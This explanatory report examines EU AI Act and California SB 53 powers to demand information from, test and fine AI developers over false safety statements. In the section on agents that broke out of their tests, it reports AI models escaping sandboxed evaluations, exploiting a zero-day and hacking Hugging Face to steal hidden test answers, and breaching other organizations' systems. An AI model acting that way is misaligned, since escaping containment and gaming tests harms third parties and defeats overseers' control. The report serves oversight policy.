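# Legal powers to demand information from AI developers and to punish false safety statements

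## What a regulator needs to know and the legal means of finding out

The companies that build the most capable AI models also do most of the safety testing on them, and governments learn the results largely from those companies. Several recent laws try to make that information reliable. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from developers, test their models and fine developers that give it incorrect information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety information and bans them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have followed California, and older US statutes against lying to the government, customers or investors also apply to AI companies. All of these laws rely partly on the fear of penalties, because regulators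 have too few people to check most of what developers tell them.

### What the developer knows

A member of the public can type questions into a released model and read the answers. The developer can also run the model with its safeguards off, examine versions that it never released, and read the records of what went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists information that developers have and outsiders often lack, including the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the model's performance on internal tests. Developers have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that non-public information will matter more over time, partly because criminals and states already misuse these systems and a developer that publishes details of its safeguards may help someone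 break them.

Part of the risk lies outside the model. Whether a company would notice one of its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) tampering with its computers depends on the company's monitoring and on the permissions it gives the agent. Nobody can judge those by chatting with the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that outside evaluators get the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work.

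A regulator also needs staff who can understand the material it receives. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Act leaves the basic testing to providers, however. Under activeMind.legal's text of *Article 55*, the provider of a model in the most capable class must evaluate it and run adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

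### What a compute threshold tells the regulator

Both laws pick out models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU rule applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, such a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. It then counts as a model with systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and calls a company that trains such a model a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

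*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using training compute as a measure because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But it calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) largely agrees, and treats compute as a less direct indicator of risk than measured capabilities. For example, a model trained on a great deal of virology and one whose developer removed the virology from its training data could each need 2 × 10^26 operations, so their compute counts would not distinguish them.

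*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs a developer's compute figure to show that the law covers the company, but cannot compel the company to hand over the figure until it has shown this. The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, because there is no product for the regulator to notice. The EU Act eases the problem by requiring providers to notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. SB 53 has no register of developers. Its drafters seem to have seen the gap, since the law requires California's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends new definitions, whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

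### One claim and five ways for it to fail

Suppose a developer releases a model in March and writes in the accompanying report that "our tests found no serious biological risk". By September, the model on sale can give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. This could have happened in several different ways.

The sentence may be a lie: the tests found the danger, and whoever wrote the sentence had seen the results.

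A company's safety report may mislead by omission if it says "our tests found no danger" but leaves out a contractor's test that found one. The statement is literally true because "our tests" covers only the tests the company ran itself.

A false safety statement may be an honest error. For example, a fault in the grading software may have scored dangerous answers as refusals, and everyone at the company believed the output.

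The test may have been weak. The software worked and the staff reported the result accurately, but the test was a multiple-choice quiz, which could not show whether the model can coach someone through laboratory work.

A safety statement can also rest on outdated test results. For example, a developer might test a model well in March, then train it further and connect it to new software in June. If nobody repeats the tests, the statement on the developer's website still describes the March results.

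An official reading the company's statement in September cannot tell whether it reflects a lie, an honest error, an omission, a weak test or a stale result. These cases differ considerably in law because only the lie and the honest error involve a statement that was false when the company wrote it. A rule against false statements, read narrowly, would not cover the other three.

### Four legal tools

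**A duty to disclose** requires the developer to publish information. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. That would at least reveal the missing contractor. The law also requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version, which helps with outdated results, although the developer's own published framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. A summary with little detail can still hide a weak test, and a lie can easily go undetected.

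**A power to demand answers** lets the regulator choose the questions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for its documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, and each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. In this case, an official could ask which questions the biology test contained, which version of the model took it and when, and whether anyone outside the company had run another test. Truthful replies would reveal the omission, the weak test and the stale result. Raw test output might even let a patient reader find the grading fault. A developer that had lied could lie again, but it would have to do so in detail and in reply to a formal question. The power's weakness is that officials must think of the right question. The European Commission also prefers to begin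 with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where those are not enough.

**A power to test** lets the regulator produce its own evidence. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through programming interfaces or to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Of the four tools, this one comes closest to verification, which means checking a developer's claim against evidence it does not control, although the developer still has to give access. A good enough test in September would find the pathogen problem whichever of the five histories lay behind it, but a poor one would repeat the developer's mistake. Even a good test would not show why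 the claim was wrong, because a lie and a grading fault leave the same discrepancy. A regulator that wants to punish someone therefore needs the paperwork too.

A penalty for false statements gives the person writing a safety statement a reason to check it first, but it doesn't uncover any information by itself. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. How much a penalty deters a developer from lying depends on its size multiplied by the chance that a regulator or court imposes it. A huge fine that they rarely impose may therefore deter less than a modest one that they impose nearly every time.

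A company that fears a ban on false statements may find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk, as a reader commented under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The objection is fair for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. It is much weaker for the transparency report, where SB 53 makes silence itself a violation. Preventing such silence is the main reason to pair a penalty for false statements with a duty to disclose.

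### Materiality and state of mind

Laws against false statements usually do not cover trivial mistakes. A statement is materially false or misleading if it is untrue, or true but deceptive, on a point that could affect the decision of the person or body relying on it. A wrong test date in the developer's report would not change anyone's decision, but an official who knew of the contractor's finding would probably open an inquiry. SB 53 uses the word "materially" without defining it, so a court may have to settle whose decisions count. Article 101 does not use the word and covers any "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It deals with small mistakes through the size of the fine, which must take account of gravity and proportionality.

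The law must also settle what the speaker had to know or intend, which lawyers call the state of mind. Negligence means the speaker took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Knowledge means the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. Intent means the speaker meant to deceive. Assuming the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, each standard would apply to the biology claim roughly as follows.

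| How the claim fails | If negligence is enough | If the law requires knowledge | If the law requires intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Punishable | Punishable | Punishable if the aim was to deceive, as it nearly always is |
| Misleading omission | Punishable if a careful developer would have mentioned the contractor | Punishable if the writer knew of the finding and knew that the report misled without it | Punishable only if the writer left it out in order to mislead |
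| Honest error | Punishable only if the company was careless, for example by never checking the grading software | Not punishable | Not punishable |
| Weak test | Punishable if a careful developer would have seen that the quiz could not support the claim | Punishable if staff knew that it could not | Punishable if the company chose the quiz to get a clean result |
| Stale result | Punishable if a careful developer would have retested or withdrawn the claim | Punishable if the company kept making the claim knowing that it no longer held | Punishable if the company kept it up in order to mislead |

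If a false statement is punishable only when the speaker knew it was false, people have a reason not to ask. A manager who never opens a contractor's email does not know what is in it, and in a large company the engineer who saw the result and the communications officer who wrote the sentence may never have met. A negligence standard removes the advantage of not knowing, but it leads to arguments about how much care is reasonable in a young science. Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives officials a standard to apply, because it requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A provider that relied on a weak test might be in breach of that duty whatever it wrote about the outcome.

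The EU Act punishes providers that act "intentionally or negligently". SB 53 sets a similar standard. Its ban on false statements does not specify a state of mind, but it exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that is sincere but careless is not protected. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists that exemption among the late amendments to the bill. Without it, the ban would have applied even to a careful developer whose statement was false because of an undetectable fault in its grading software.

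### "Trust but verify"

California's law, SB 53, grew out of an earlier AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and convened a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group's final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, came out on 17 June 2025 and proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Three weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53 around that approach, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

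*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which the government trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Cuéllar, one of the co-authors, helped design this approach, so the paper is partly the designers' own account of it.

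How much of the second half reached the statute is open to dispute. One version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, a date that an earlier California Assembly committee analysis said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted text does not require them. ARI's advocacy brief *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The wording of the act favors ARI's view. SB 53 provides state officials with reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but it creates no power to demand a developer's test records or to test a model. The EU Act contains all four tools, though the Commission has been able to enforce them against providers of general-purpose models only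 since 2 August 2026.

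## The EU's power to demand documents and answers

The Commission first used its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models in late August 2026, three weeks after it got them, to ask for information. By early December it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, but it had not fined anyone. It had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers during tests. How useful the answers are depends on what the Commission may ask and what a company risks by answering badly.

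### What the Commission may ask

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider drew up to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. A provider that has none to send is in effect admitting a breach. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which include reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

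The power to ask for "any additional information" is much wider. It could cover raw test results, incident logs or internal messages in which staff argued about a release. But the information must be necessary for judging compliance, so the power doesn't cover questions about things the Act does not regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually rely on that limit.

Before it sends a request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. The Office can use the dialogue to learn which records exist and what the company calls them, which helps it ask better questions. It can also skip the dialogue if it doesn't want to reveal what it is looking for.

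The Act's scientific panel can also prompt a request. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If the panel needs information for its own work, it can send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission then decides whether to put the questions to the provider. The panel has a stronger tool in the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a particular model may pose a concrete risk. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on such an alert, as Stieffatre explains in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

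Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for a bad answer. Article 91 lets the Commission choose the length of the deadline. These requirements protect the company, which can check each question against the stated purpose. They also affect any later punishment, because whether a reply is "incomplete" depends on what the Commission asked for. Suppose the Commission questions the developer whose own biology test found nothing alarming and which kept quiet about its contractor's alarming result. If asked to "summarize your biological testing", the company can argue that every summary leaves something out. Omitting the contractor's test would make the reply clearly incomplete if the Commission had asked the company to "list every biological test that anyone ran on this model, with dates and results".

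The provider's legal representatives must supply the answer, or its lawyers may do so on their behalf. Under the European Commission's text of Article 91, clients "remain fully responsible" if their lawyers send something incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A company cannot escape a fine by showing that an outside law firm wrote the misleading paragraph, so it has to check the lawyers' draft against what its engineers know, which takes considerable work in a large company. Article 91 does not require any individual employee to swear to the answer, and the fine under Article 101 falls on the provider.

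### One cap for every kind of breach

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for four kinds of misconduct: breaking the Act's rules on models, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a corrective measure, and refusing access for a model evaluation. The Commission must show at least negligence but does not have to prove an underlying safety breach first. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, describing refusing a request or giving misleading answers as "finable on its own".

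Some published accounts give a lower figure. The Lawfare article on the AI Office's powers puts the maximum for ignoring an information request at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's text of Article 101 contains no such tier. The 1% figure belongs to Article 99(5), which covers other operators, such as makers of high-risk AI products, that give false information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify those products. (The Reuters report by Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, has 1.5%, which was the number in the political deal of December 2023.)

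The two tiers are easy to confuse because the AI Office now applies both. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the Office in direct charge of certain AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. According to Lawfare, these are systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and systems that form part of very large online platforms. For these systems, *Article 75c* punishes misleading answers at the lower Article 99(5) rate.

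| | Questions about a model | Questions about an AI system the Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on fines | 101 | 75c and 99 |
| Maximum for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Maximum for most other breaches | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Daily payments to force an answer | None provided for in Article 101's list of powers | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, for each day of delay |

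A company like OpenAI makes both a model and a chatbot built on it, so either regime can apply to it. A misleading statement about the same safeguard could bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover if the Office had asked about the model, and up to 1% if it had asked about the chatbot. Officials who want the higher maximum fine to apply have good reason to ask about the model.

The single cap also removes an incentive to lie. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion has broken its safety duties and receives a question about them. An honest answer exposes it to a fine of up to €300 million. If the maximum fine for lying were €100 million, the provider might risk that fine to hide the larger liability. Under Article 101, the maximum is the same for the lie and the breach. For AI systems, at least on paper, the maximum fine for lying can still be lower than the fine for the breach it hides.

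A company that stalls, however, faces penalties much sooner over a system than over a model. At the top rate, a company that withholds information about a system loses 1% of its annual turnover after 73 days and 3% after 219 days, and the payments continue after that. The Office can start these payments once it has requested the information by formal decision. A company that stalls over a model faces a single fine at the end of a proceeding, though the Commission must take the duration of the breach into account when it sets the fine.

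For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of their turnover. For the largest companies, the 3% limit is far higher. Lawfare calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. The same article notes that 3% is lower than the maximum of 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and 4% under its data protection law, but those are the top rates for any breach. For misleading answers, EU competition law caps the fine at 1% of turnover, as did the EU's merger rules when the Commission fined Facebook in 2017. The AI Act's percentage cap for a misleading answer is three times as high.

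Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the detailed procedure, including rules on written observations, access to the Commission's file and time limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can challenge it in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

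### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has a close view of the process and perhaps an interest in making compliance look demanding. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said only that requests had been sent that week, which is consistent with Mätzler's date. The reports that give an October date concern the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents.

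Accounts also differ on which companies received which questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv gives the same number for companies that received questions about copyright. It reports that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, and that Virkkunen explained that the Commission had skipped providers with which it was already in close contact. Probably most of the 30 or so companies got questions about the duties that apply to every provider, and a smaller group also got the safety questions. Mätzler's account supports this, as he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article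 55.

Virkkunen said the Commission asked companies how they protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. In a speech on 9 October, she added that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

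The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal inquiries. The formal power is clearly useful here because the informal approach had failed, and anyone can check a company's website to see whether the summary is missing.

Answers to the safety questions are harder to check. A company can describe its monitoring in detail, but the Commission has no simple way to tell whether that monitoring works. The answer still has some value because it commits the company to a specific account. If an incident later shows that nobody was watching the logs, the Commission can fine the company for the false account as well as for the lapse. But the Commission first has to learn of the discrepancy. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that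 build on the models. These may be the more practical checks on companies' answers.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", a technical term in EU competition law. Under that law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, though it risks a fine if it replies misleadingly. The Commission must issue a formal decision before it can punish a company for not replying. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't reply and can fine it only if that request fails too. The wording of Articles 91 and 101 is stricter. A provider "shall supply" the information, and failing to comply with a request is enough for a fine. The Commission may have chosen the gentler sequence only as a practice, so a company can't be sure of getting a second request.

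### The agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. According to The Next Web, they reached the internet through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, and then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests.

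Foo reported that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were waiting for more information and would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. They could not yet have followed up that way, because their enforcement powers began on 2 August.

In another incident, in May, OpenAI models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act requires. This exposes a weakness in any power to ask questions, because an official who has not heard of an incident has no reason to ask about it. A company that has stayed silent has also not given an answer that Article 101 could punish as misleading. Failing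 to report can itself be a breach, but the Commission can act on it only if it finds out.

The Commission's tone hardened in September. On the 11th, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could even recall models, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office had judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

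The Commission's follow-up questions suggest what the documents lacked. According to a Commission spokesperson's list in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

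The first of those questions is useful because it demands the total number of incidents. A company that publishes its own incident reports can choose which incidents to cover, describing each one truthfully while leaving out the rest. If it must give a total, replies "four", and a fifth incident later comes to light, the reply was wrong, and the remaining dispute is over whether the company was negligent and what counts as an incident. The members of the scientific panel raised a related concern when they met Virkkunen in October, warning her that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

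The question about changed practices is much less useful, because any company can list new safeguards. The Commission would need to see them in operation or test the model to learn whether they work.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can pursue these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, and that it is a stretch to say a developer put an escaped agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market" that fit badly when a model has not been released but has already interacted with real systems.

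The Commission has given two answers that don't quite match. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply throughout a model's life, starting with its large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training. An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

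The broader reading has some support. The Act requires providers to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while they are still developing it, so some duties begin before release. The Commission also treats the RubyGems incident as one that OpenAI had to report, although it too began in a test. Finally, providers must assess risks such as loss of control, which they can hardly do properly if they start on the day of release.

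However, a narrow exemption would give the words "research, testing and development" little effect. Those words also serve a purpose, because a company that feared an investigation over every failed experiment might run fewer dangerous-capability tests, which would make everyone less safe. The official's market-impact test is an attempt to address both concerns, but it comes from an anonymous remark to a journalist, and a court may ask where in the Act it is written.

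Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models the companies were testing, because it covers work before a model reaches the market. Once a model with systemic risk is on sale, its provider must keep assessing and reducing its risks. Euronews describes the models in both incidents as not yet on the EU market, but The Next Web calls one of the two OpenAI models the company's flagship, which raises the question of whether it was already on sale. The Commission would not comment when a journalist asked in September which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

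The dispute affects the Commission's power to demand information as well as its power to impose fines. If testing lies wholly outside the Act, OpenAI can argue that questions about a test are not "necessary" for assessing compliance. The Commission's best reply is probably that it is checking whether companies meet their duties for models they already sell, since they often use the same staff, security rules and monitoring tools for those models and for testing. On that view, it could demand an account of the Hugging Face break-in and impose a fine if the account was misleading, even if it could never impose one for the break-in itself.

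### What a company may decline to answer

EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves, which the Court of Justice set out in *Orkem v Commission*, a competition case decided in 1989. The Commission suspected a cartel among makers of thermoplastics and had ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer a list of questions. The Court held that companies have no general right to silence. They must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even when the material helps to prove the case against them. But the Commission may not force a company to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself. It could therefore ask who had attended the producers' meetings, but it could not ask Orkem to describe how the participants had shared out sales quotas, since any answer would have conceded that they had done so.

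Article 91 does not mention this right. The Court derived it from general rights of defense, so the Court would probably apply the same rule to requests under the AI Act. The Commission could then ask OpenAI when its staff first noticed traffic to Hugging Face, who received the alert and what the logs show. It could not compel OpenAI to say whether its risk assessment had failed to meet the requirements of Article 55. This limit matters little to a safety regulator, because logs and test results are more useful than a confession. The question about changed practices is harder to classify. A company that writes "we now review the logs every hour" reveals that it did not do so before, but it is stating a fact and not admitting a breach.

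*Orkem* can protect a company that refuses to answer a question, but not one that gives a false answer. A company that thinks a question goes too far must say so and leave the answer blank.

For models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Act as adopted in 2024 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then the Commission can ask about such a model, but a provider that admits to having no documentation for it may not be in breach. This grace period matters less every month, because companies replace their leading models quickly and models released after the cutoff get no extra time. It could still matter for an old model that many businesses have built into their products, or if a provider presents a new model as an update to an old one.

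### Replies, but no fine yet

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission was assessing the replies and had so far "only sent requests for information". It also cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the dispute over testing would be central to the case. These reports don't suggest that the Commission suspects either company of answering falsely.

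In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which all work on AI policy, urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with the Act's stronger powers. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. According to Soares, Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, called the requests to companies without training-data summaries "a necessary first step" but said they could not enforce the Act alone.

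The Commission has political reasons to hesitate before imposing fines. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, The Next Web reported, and the companies the Commission has most reason to investigate are American. A provider weighing the risk of a vague or misleading reply will consider both the 3% cap on fines and how likely the Commission is to impose one.

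Even a determined Commission would need time to fine an AI developer. Lawfare's closest comparison is the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect, and imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, in December 2025. An AI case that opened in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would end in late 2028. The models that broke into Hugging Face will probably be long out of use by then. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can already respond to regulators by saying they have shut a model down and moved on to another.

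## The EU's power to test models and inspect companies

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test whether a model is dangerous, or appoint someone else to test it, rather than rely only on fines that may come too late to help. The Commission can demand the same level of access to the model that the company's own engineers have. By early December 2026, it had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, and the team that would run one had fewer than 40 people.

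### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's text of Article 92 allows the AI Office to test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the answers it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. The office may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks across the EU, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

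The Commission has to request documents before it tests a model for compliance, but not before it tests one to investigate systemic risk. It could therefore test a new frontier model for systemic risk in the week the model goes on sale, without sending any questions first. Most cases will probably still escalate as Lawfare describes, from requests to evaluations to corrective measures. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, wanted the detailed rules to describe access to a model as a last resort.

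The wording also matters for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins, which the Office found insufficient, as Constantin reported. Because the Office had not gathered those documents under Article 91, a lawyer could have objected if the Office had gone straight to a compliance test. The Office's later formal requests removed that objection.

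Before testing a model, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states and cannot veto a test. The Commission's request for access must then give reasons and include the same details as a request for information, such as the deadline and the possible fines. Before the request is made, the Office may again hold a structured dialogue with the provider, this time about its internal tests and safeguards.

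### How deep the access goes

Article 92 mentions only APIs (the interfaces through which software sends queries to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could have disputed the scope of that phrase in court for years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, provides a list that settles much of that question.

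Officials may ask for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. With the weights, an evaluator can run the model on separate computers, train it further, and study its internal activity while it answers. Officials may also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. An evaluator could, for example, pause an agent halfway through a task, alter its notes, and see what it does next. The list of what officials may request includes every level of access that the provider's employees have, and it is not exhaustive.

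The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could technically comply while offering a connection so slow that a week of testing took three months. More generally, the provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

The list omits access to a model without its safeguards. Developers usually test a model both without safeguards, to see the most it can do, and with them, to see how much danger remains for the public. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to state that its powers cover both versions, but the final text includes no such statement. Officials would still have a decent argument for access to the version without safeguards, since a filter that blocks every question about pathogens is a technical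 constraint on a test of what the model knows about them, and the provider's own safety staff normally work with unfiltered versions.

The fiercest dispute was over the Commission's power to order a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. Uuk supports this power because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behavior to them. CCIA Europe objects that logs are a basic security measure and that Article 55 requires providers to protect these models against attack. It would prefer secrecy commitments and a controlled test environment. Both concerns are reasonable. A security team should worry about anyone who has a frontier model's weights and leaves no trace, but a test is much less useful if the company can watch it. The regulation allows such orders only "to the extent necessary", so the Commission will have to justify each one.

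### Who does the testing

The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. For other experts, it normally publishes a call for expressions of interest. It may use the responses to build a standing list and later appoint experts from that list without a new selection procedure. It can also hire evaluators through ordinary EU procurement.

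Independent experts are hard to find because the people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments as an evaluator, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies anyone. By comparison, Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

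Uuk proposed phasing that rule in. He would have barred current ties to any provider but ignored past ones until August 2028, so that engineers could move from industry into evaluation while the field is small. After that, a conflict of interest within the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. He also wanted to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it. The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests and stay independent while they serve, but it does not bar them from joining a provider afterwards.

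Companies gained a limited say over who tests their models. They may send the Commission "reasoned observations" about an expert. But to make the Commission consider ending the expert's appointment, the observations must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the Act's criteria, a standard that few objections will meet.

### From a test to a fine

The Commission can ask questions or test a model without opening proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, and later sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The provider may read the documents that the findings cite, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts the provider has named in advance may see the full file. The Commission then either imposes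 a fine or closes the case.

The Commission may reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a company that ends a case with a false answer can't rely on the result. The time limits also leave many years for a leak or a whistleblower to expose a false statement. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and every further request for information, request for access or invitation to a dialogue about the same conduct restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. If a company gives a misleading reply on 1 October 2026 and the Commission asks a follow-up question in March 2030, the Commission has until March 2035 to fine the company. More follow-ups could extend the deadline to 1 October 2036, and time spent in court could extend it further.

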